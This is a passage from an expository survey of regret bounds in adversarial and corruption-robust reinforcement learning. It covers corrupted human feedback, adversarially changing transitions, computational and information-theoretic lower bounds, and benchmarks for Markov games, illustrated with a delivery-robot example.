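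This better rate relies on a regression method that is too slow for large problems. With a faster alternative, the squared error of the regression grows as √ε instead of ε. For ε = 0.01, the error itself is of order 0.32 instead of 0.1. Even without corruption, the guaranteed bound on the loss shrinks only as N^(−1/4) for N recorded episodes, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

### Corrupted human feedback

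Some agents learn from human judgements instead of numerical rewards. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an agent that asks a person after each episode whether it did better than a fixed reference. An attacker sees the answer and can reverse it, up to C times over K episodes.

The agent maximises its average reward over the worst fraction α of episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk. For the delivery robot with α = 0.5, the worst half of bridge trips includes all the failures and has an average reward of 0.6, so the bridge is still better than the road. With α = 0.25, the bridge's average is only 0.2.

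The method uses uncertainty weighting. It sets each comparison's weight after seeing the episode but before receiving the answer, so the attacker cannot influence the weight by reversing that answer. If the agent knows the transitions, its regret is of order

(d/κ) · √(K/α) + (d/κ) · C/α

Here κ measures how strongly the person's answers depend on differences in reward. With K = 10,000 and C = 50, and leaving out the factor d/κ, the total is 150 for an agent that maximises its ordinary average and 816 for α = 0.1. The effect of corruption alone rises tenfold, from 50 to 500, because an error about one of the worst episodes can count ten times as much. The factor 1/κ, which is at least 4 in the commonly used logistic model of human choice, increases the total further.

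Ni and Lai tested the method against four kinds of attack, with both known and unknown transitions. It consistently had lower regret than a version that also allowed for C reversed answers but gave every comparison equal weight. This supports the weighting, but it doesn't show how the method compares with other defences.

The method needs an upper limit on C and assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features. It also assumes that honest answers follow a known statistical model, which may be the hardest condition to meet. If people consistently misjudge one kind of episode, their answers can be wrong far more than C times without any attacker.

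## Regret limits when the dynamics are fully adversarial

A regret bound of order √T + C is useless against an adversary who changes the transitions in every episode, because C then grows as fast as the number of episodes. When the adversary can choose entirely new transitions and rewards for each of K episodes, regret is measured against the best fixed policy over the whole sequence of altered environments, as in Jin and colleagues' work.

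If each trip involves only one choice between the road and the bridge, this adversary causes little trouble. However the payoffs of the two options change, Exp3 has regret of order √(2K) over K trips, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 trips that is about 141, or 0.014 per trip. If the bridge is open on 80% of days, the robot earns nearly 0.8 per trip even if the adversary picks the days. The difficulty comes from episodes with many steps. Below, H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions.

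### Why changing rewards are easier than changing transitions

With fixed transitions, a policy visits each state and takes each action there with a fixed frequency. These frequencies, q(s, a) for each step, are the policy's occupancy measure. If a policy takes the robot to the market on 30% of trips and the adversary changes what the market pays each day, the policy's expected earnings there are still 0.3 times the total of the daily payments. The learner can therefore search a fixed, convex set of occupancy measures for one that does well against the changing rewards. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) note in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* that regret in this setting can grow as √K and only polynomially with H, S and A.

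Schlisselberg and colleagues explain why the method fails when transitions change. The same policy might take the robot to the market on 90% of trips under one day's transitions and never under the next day's. The benchmark policy therefore no longer has a single occupancy measure, and the set the learner would search changes every day.

Estimating the average transitions does not solve the problem either. Suppose a robot's route crosses two bridges that are both open on even days and both closed on odd days. The robot succeeds on half of its trips and earns a reward of 1 each time, so the route is worth 0.5. The average dynamics treat the bridges as independent, each open half the time, so a planner using them would value the route at only 0.25 and choose a safe route worth 0.4 instead. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) identifies this mismatch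 as the source of the corruption penalty in earlier bounds.

### Policies that need a memory

An ordinary MDP has at least one optimal policy that is Markov, meaning that it chooses actions based only on the current state and step. Wang and colleagues show that this is no longer true when the transitions change between episodes.

In one example, five episodes alternate between two sets of transitions, so the first set applies three times. The agent passes through a different intermediate state under each set, then arrives at the same final state, where the correct action depends on which set applies. The best Markov policy picks the action that is correct in three of the five episodes, for an average loss of 2/5. A policy that remembers the intermediate state loses nothing.

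The history can contain information about the current dynamics, as in robust MDPs without rectangularity. Regret against the best history-dependent policy is therefore stricter than regret against the best Markov policy, and the limits for the two differ greatly.

### Too hard to compute

An agent may have all the information it needs and still be unable to use it in a reasonable time. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) studies a learner that sees the complete transitions and losses after every round. The learner can work out what each policy would have lost, so it keeps a weight for each policy and lowers the weights of those that do badly. The regret of such a method depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm, so the learner needs little data even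 when there are many policies. But it has to update a weight for every one of them. With 20 steps, two states and two actions, there are 2⁴⁰ deterministic Markov policies, or about 1.1 trillion, although the natural logarithm of that number is only about 28.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that a fast method probably doesn't exist, by relating the task to a problem called learning parity with noise. In that problem, a learner receives a list of n bits each day and must predict a label, 0 or 1. The label is usually 1 if a fixed, secret subset of the positions contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to predict nearly as well as someone who knows the subset. The fastest algorithm that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues cite takes time 2^(n/log n), up to a constant in the exponent, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that the problem is hard.

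The proof turns each list of bits into a road map with two parallel lanes, a and b. The robot starts in lane a and passes n junctions. At junction i it may change lanes only if bit i is 1. Ending in lane a gives a loss of 1 if the day's label is "odd", and ending in lane b gives a loss of 1 if it is "even". One policy changes lanes at every junction in the secret subset where the map allows it. This policy ends in lane b exactly when the number of 1s in the subset is odd, so it incurs a loss only on days when the label is wrong. A fast learner with low regret would incur a loss on few more days than this policy, so its final lane would predict the label well.

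The robot in this proof sees each day's map before it sets out and all the costs afterwards, so the difficulty is purely computational. The proof also requires the adversary to control both the maps and the costs. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for adversarial maps when the costs come from a fixed distribution. They give another for adversarial costs when there are few different maps, with regret proportional to the number of maps times √T over T rounds. Even-Dar and colleagues claimed a similar hardness result in 2004, but their proof contained an error and the claim was withdrawn.

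### A secret sequence of actions

Unlimited computing power does not help an agent that sees too little. Under bandit feedback, Tian and colleagues proved that regret must be at least of order

min { K, √(2^H · K) }

Schlisselberg and colleagues extend this result to any number of actions with a short proof.

Suppose each trip has H forks with A routes at each. The adversary picks a secret sequence of H routes and keeps it for all K trips. At every fork the robot is in either the left or the right lane. Before the first trip, the adversary tosses a fair coin for every later fork of every trip to decide which lane is good there. The rules are:

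1. The robot starts each trip in the good lane.
2. From the good lane, the secret route leads to the good lane at the next fork, and any other route leads to the bad one.
3. From the bad lane, every route leads to the bad lane at the next fork.
4. At the end of the trip, the robot gets a reward of 1 with probability ½ + ε if it followed the whole secret sequence, and with probability ½ otherwise.

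Because each fork has its own coin, the robot is equally likely to end up in the left or right lane whether its choice was correct or wrong. The lanes therefore tell it nothing about its progress, and a policy that reacts to them is equivalent to one that randomizes its choices. The only evidence is the final reward, which depends only on whether all H choices were correct.

The robot therefore has the same problem as someone choosing among M = A^H slot machines, one of which pays slightly more often than the rest. It takes of order 1/ε² tries to tell a probability of ½ + ε from one of ½. In K trips the robot can try the average sequence only K/M times. If the adversary sets ε to a small constant times √(M/K), this is too few, and for some choice of the secret the robot will follow the wrong sequence on a large share of its trips. It loses ε on each of these, so its regret is of order

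ε · K = √(M · K) = √(A^H · K)

If K is smaller than M, this value of ε may be too large to be valid. The adversary can then use a constant such as ¼ instead, and the robot's regret grows in proportion to K. The benchmark is an ordinary Markov policy that takes the secret route at each fork, regardless of the lane, and earns ½ + ε on every trip.

With two routes at each of 20 forks, there are 1,048,576 possible sequences. The regret bound is therefore trivial until about a million trips, which would take about 2,870 years at one trip a day. After 100 million trips, the bound is still about 0.1 per trip, ignoring constants.

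The adversary makes the task hard just by changing which lane is good, and doesn't need to watch the robot or react to it. If the left lane were always the good one, the robot would see where it went wrong and could learn the secret one fork at a time, so 19 failed trips would be enough to find every route except the last. In the support-shift example, the agent could not prepare for states it never visited, but here the robot visits both lanes constantly and still learns nothing from them.

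With more than two states, the adversary can divide them into S/2 pairs, each with its own secret action sequence and its own share of the episodes. Summing the regret over all pairs raises the lower bound to √(S · A^H · K).

### Seeing the opponent's moves

Tian and colleagues state their result for Markov games, which are MDPs where an opponent's actions also affect the rewards and transitions. If the agent can't see those actions, they have the same effect as transitions that change without explanation.

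Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, prove that seeing the moves is not enough. In one of their games, the opponent draws one of H Markov policies at random in each episode, and regret is at least of order

min { K, 2^H } / H

For 20 steps, this is about a twentieth of K for the first million episodes. The agent sees what the opponent did but not which policy it was following, so it doesn't know what the opponent would have done elsewhere. An opponent with a single fixed policy can be just as hard to learn against if the policy depends on the episode's history, because the opponent can remember things that the current state does not show the agent.

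Liu, Wang and Jin also strengthen the computational result. They show that achieving low regret remains computationally hard even if the agent knows the rules of the game, the opponent draws from a small known set of Markov policies, and the opponent reveals its choice after each episode.

### How much feedback the agent needs

Schlisselberg and colleagues work out how the limits change when the agent observes more. In the table, "everything" means the agent learns all of an episode's rewards or transitions after the episode ends, and "own path" means it learns only about the states it visited and the actions it took. Regret is measured against the best Markov policy. The bounds omit constants and some logarithms.

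| Rewards seen | Transitions seen | Regret is at least | An algorithm achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Everything | √(H³ · S · K · log A) | √(H³ · S · K · log A) |
| Own path | Everything | √(H³ · S · A · K) | √(H³ · S² · A · K · log A) |
| Everything | Own path | √(S · A^(H−1) · K) | √(S · A^H · K) |
| Own path | Own path | √(S · A^H · K) | √(S · A^H · K) |

The exponential term depends on whether the agent sees the transitions. If an episode grows from 20 steps to 40, the bounds in the first two rows rise by a factor of 2.8. With two actions, those in the last two rows rise by a factor of 1,024.

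An agent that knows an episode's complete transitions can calculate how often any policy would have visited each state, so one episode provides evidence even about policies the agent has never tried. In the secret-sequence task, the robot could work out the answer from the transitions of a single trip. At each fork before the last, every route from the bad lane leads to the same place, while in the other lane only the secret route leads somewhere else.

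Missing rewards do less harm. If the robot saw the market's payment today, it can use that payment to evaluate every policy that might have gone there, because it knows how likely each one was to go. It therefore has to estimate one reward for each state and action at each step, rather than one for each sequence of H actions.

An agent that sees only its own path can still learn about some policies it did not follow, because any policy that would have taken the same actions in the states it visited would have had the same result. This is why the last row contains A^H instead of the number of policies. With two states, two actions and 20 steps, A^H is about a million, while the number of policies is about a trillion.

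The algorithms in the table keep a weight for every deterministic Markov policy, so they are practical only for tiny tasks. Full feedback on transitions is also a demanding requirement. The delivery robot would need a report each evening on every road and bridge in the city, including those it did not go near.

Liu, Wang and Jin prove that, over K episodes of H steps each, regret against history-dependent policies must be at least of order min { K, 2^H }, even if the opponent uses only deterministic Markov policies and reveals each one afterwards. The logarithm of the number of history-dependent policies also grows exponentially with H. Regret can be much lower if the opponent keeps to a small set of policies. It then depends on the size of that set, which the agent need not know in advance.

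### The limit for policies with memory

Under bandit feedback, Wang and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret against the best history-dependent policy is of order

√( (S · A)^H · K )

apart from logarithms, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions available at each step. The algorithm never estimates the transitions. It uses the fact that a policy's expected loss can be written as a sum over all possible paths through an episode:

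Σ [ product of the policy's action probabilities ] × [ product of the transition probabilities × loss on the path ]

The agent can compute the first bracket for any policy. The second bracket is unknown and changes every episode, but it does not depend on the policy, so the agent can treat it as a loss attached to each path. After each episode, the agent estimates this loss for the path it followed by dividing the episode's total loss by the probability of the actions it took, and it sets the estimate for every other path to 0. The estimate is correct on average, except for the effect of a small constant that the algorithm adds to the divisor for stability. The agent then picks the policy that minimizes the sum of the estimated total loss so far and a term that discourages sudden changes.

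These estimates are extremely noisy. If the robot chose at random at each of 20 two-way forks, a loss of 1 would be estimated as about a million on the path it took and as 0 on all the others. Such errors take a huge number of episodes to average out.

Wang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the exponential term. In their hard task, the correct actions depend on the states the agent has seen. Roughly, each of the S^H state sequences has its own secret sequence of actions. With two states, two actions and 20 steps, (S · A)^H is about 1.1 trillion, while the corresponding number for Markov policies, S · A^H, is about 2.1 million. Average regret goes to zero in both cases, but the guarantee has no practical value for an agent with a realistic number of episodes.

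### When only a few steps are vulnerable

An attacker rarely controls every step of a task, so Schlisselberg and colleagues consider an adversary who can change the transitions at only Λ fixed steps of each episode. Transitions at the other steps follow fixed but unknown probabilities, though rewards may change at any step. A bound based on total corruption would be useless even for Λ = 1.

Their solution is to separate what the adversary controls from what stays the same. Suppose traffic lets the robot reach the bridge in time on 90% of trips. The adversary then decides whether the bridge is open, and if the robot gets across, it finds the customer at home half the time. If the bridge is open with probability ϱ on a given day, the robot serves the customer with probability

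0.9 × ϱ × 0.5 = 0.45 · ϱ

The 0.45 is the same every day, so the robot can learn it from experience and treat ϱ times the customer's payment as that day's reward. This turns the task into one with fixed transitions and changing rewards, which existing methods can handle.

The general version uses a conditioned occupancy measure. A condition, c, records what happened at each adversarial step so far: the state, the action and the next state. The ordinary occupancy measure in episode k is then

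q(s, a) = Σ μ(s, a, c) · ϱₖ(c)

where the sum runs over all conditions. Here ϱₖ(c) is the probability that the adversary's transitions in episode k produce the recorded next states, given the recorded states and actions. The conditioned measure, μ(s, a, c), depends only on the policy and the fixed transitions, so it does not change between episodes.

The table gives the part of the regret that depends on Λ. The last column gives the factor by which this part grows with each additional adversarial step when there are ten states and two actions.

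| Benchmark | Position of the adversarial steps | Regret | Factor per extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-dependent policies | Anywhere | H · √(K · S^(2Λ+1) · A^(Λ+1)) | 14.1 |
| History-dependent policies | Consecutive | H · √(K · S^(Λ+2) · A^(Λ+1)) | 4.5 |
| Markov policies | Consecutive | H · √(K · S³ · A^(Λ+1)) | 1.4 |

The second row follows the paper's theorem, while its abstract gives a slightly smaller power of S. In all three rows, the bound is exponential in the number of adversarial steps rather than the length of the episode, and it doesn't depend on how drastic the adversary's changes are.

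Consecutive steps are easier because the next state recorded at one step must match the starting state recorded at the following step, which leaves fewer possible conditions. For the last row, the agent commits to a plan for the whole block of adversarial steps when it reaches the block. Each episode then provides evidence about every plan that would have led to the same actions. This method has lower regret but is computationally inefficient. The method for history-dependent policies runs in time polynomial in S^Λ, A^Λ, H and K, which is manageable if Λ is small.

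The model counts vulnerable steps rather than vulnerable places. If packets in a network can reach a single compromised router at any of ten steps, all ten steps count as adversarial.

The agent also has to know which steps are adversarial. If it knows only how many there are, Schlisselberg and colleagues run a separate copy of the algorithm for every possible set of adversarial steps, which means 1,140 copies for three adversarial steps out of 20. A version of Exp3 chooses one copy to control each episode, and only that copy learns from the episode.

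The copy with the correct set must run often enough to learn, so every copy gets a minimum probability ξ of being chosen. The episodes this gives to wrong copies add regret of order ξ · K, and the limited data for the correct copy adds regret of order √(K/ξ). Raising ξ increases the first term and reduces the second. The two are equal at ξ = K^(−1/3), where regret grows as K^(2/3) instead of √K. For a million episodes, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, before the other factors. Schlisselberg and colleagues think this rate can probably be improved, because it comes from running whole copies as black boxes rather than from any proved limit.

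### Weaker benchmarks

Another way to avoid exponential regret is to compare the agent with a weaker benchmark than the best policy in hindsight. Tian and colleagues use the minimax value of the Markov game, the most the agent can guarantee itself against any opponent. They give an efficient algorithm with regret of order K^(2/3) against this benchmark, even when the agent cannot see the opponent's moves.

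The minimax value can be a very weak benchmark. In an example from Liu, Wang and Jin, an opponent at rock-paper-scissors plays rock for the first half of the games and paper for the second. Always playing paper would win half the games and draw the rest, but the minimax value is 0, so a player who chooses at random has no regret on average. In the two-route example, the minimax value falls to 0.5 if a saboteur can close the bridge at will. A robot that always takes the road then has zero regret, even if the saboteur closes the bridge on only one day in five.

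*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter benchmark, the empirical Nash value. It also assumes the worst case at every state, but only among the policies the opponent actually used. Against an opponent who never changes policy, it equals the value of the best policy in hindsight. The paper's algorithm has regret of order √K in that case and K^(2/3) in the worst case.

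Earlier methods had trouble improving on K^(2/3) because their estimates adapt too slowly. Suppose a state causes no loss for 990,000 episodes and then a loss of 1 in each of the next 10,000. A running average of the losses rises only to 0.01 by the end. The estimates for those last 10,000 episodes sum to less than 100, while the real losses sum to 10,000. Discarding old data faster would make the estimates reflect the change sooner, but they would be noisier the rest of the time.

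In November 2026 the same group reached √K in the worst case too. The algorithm in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, which they developed with help from OpenAI's GPT-6, has regret of order

H^(3/2) · S · √(A · K)

apart from logarithms. Instead of relying on one running average for each state, it keeps a large collection of candidate predictions of future losses and learns which to trust. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of states, so the algorithm is not yet practical.

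The saboteur can still easily lower the empirical benchmark. If the saboteur closes the bridge with probability 0.2 every day, the benchmark is 0.8 per trip, and the robot has to learn to take the bridge. But if the saboteur is certain to close the bridge on even one day, the benchmark for every day falls to 0.5, and a robot that never leaves the road has no regret.
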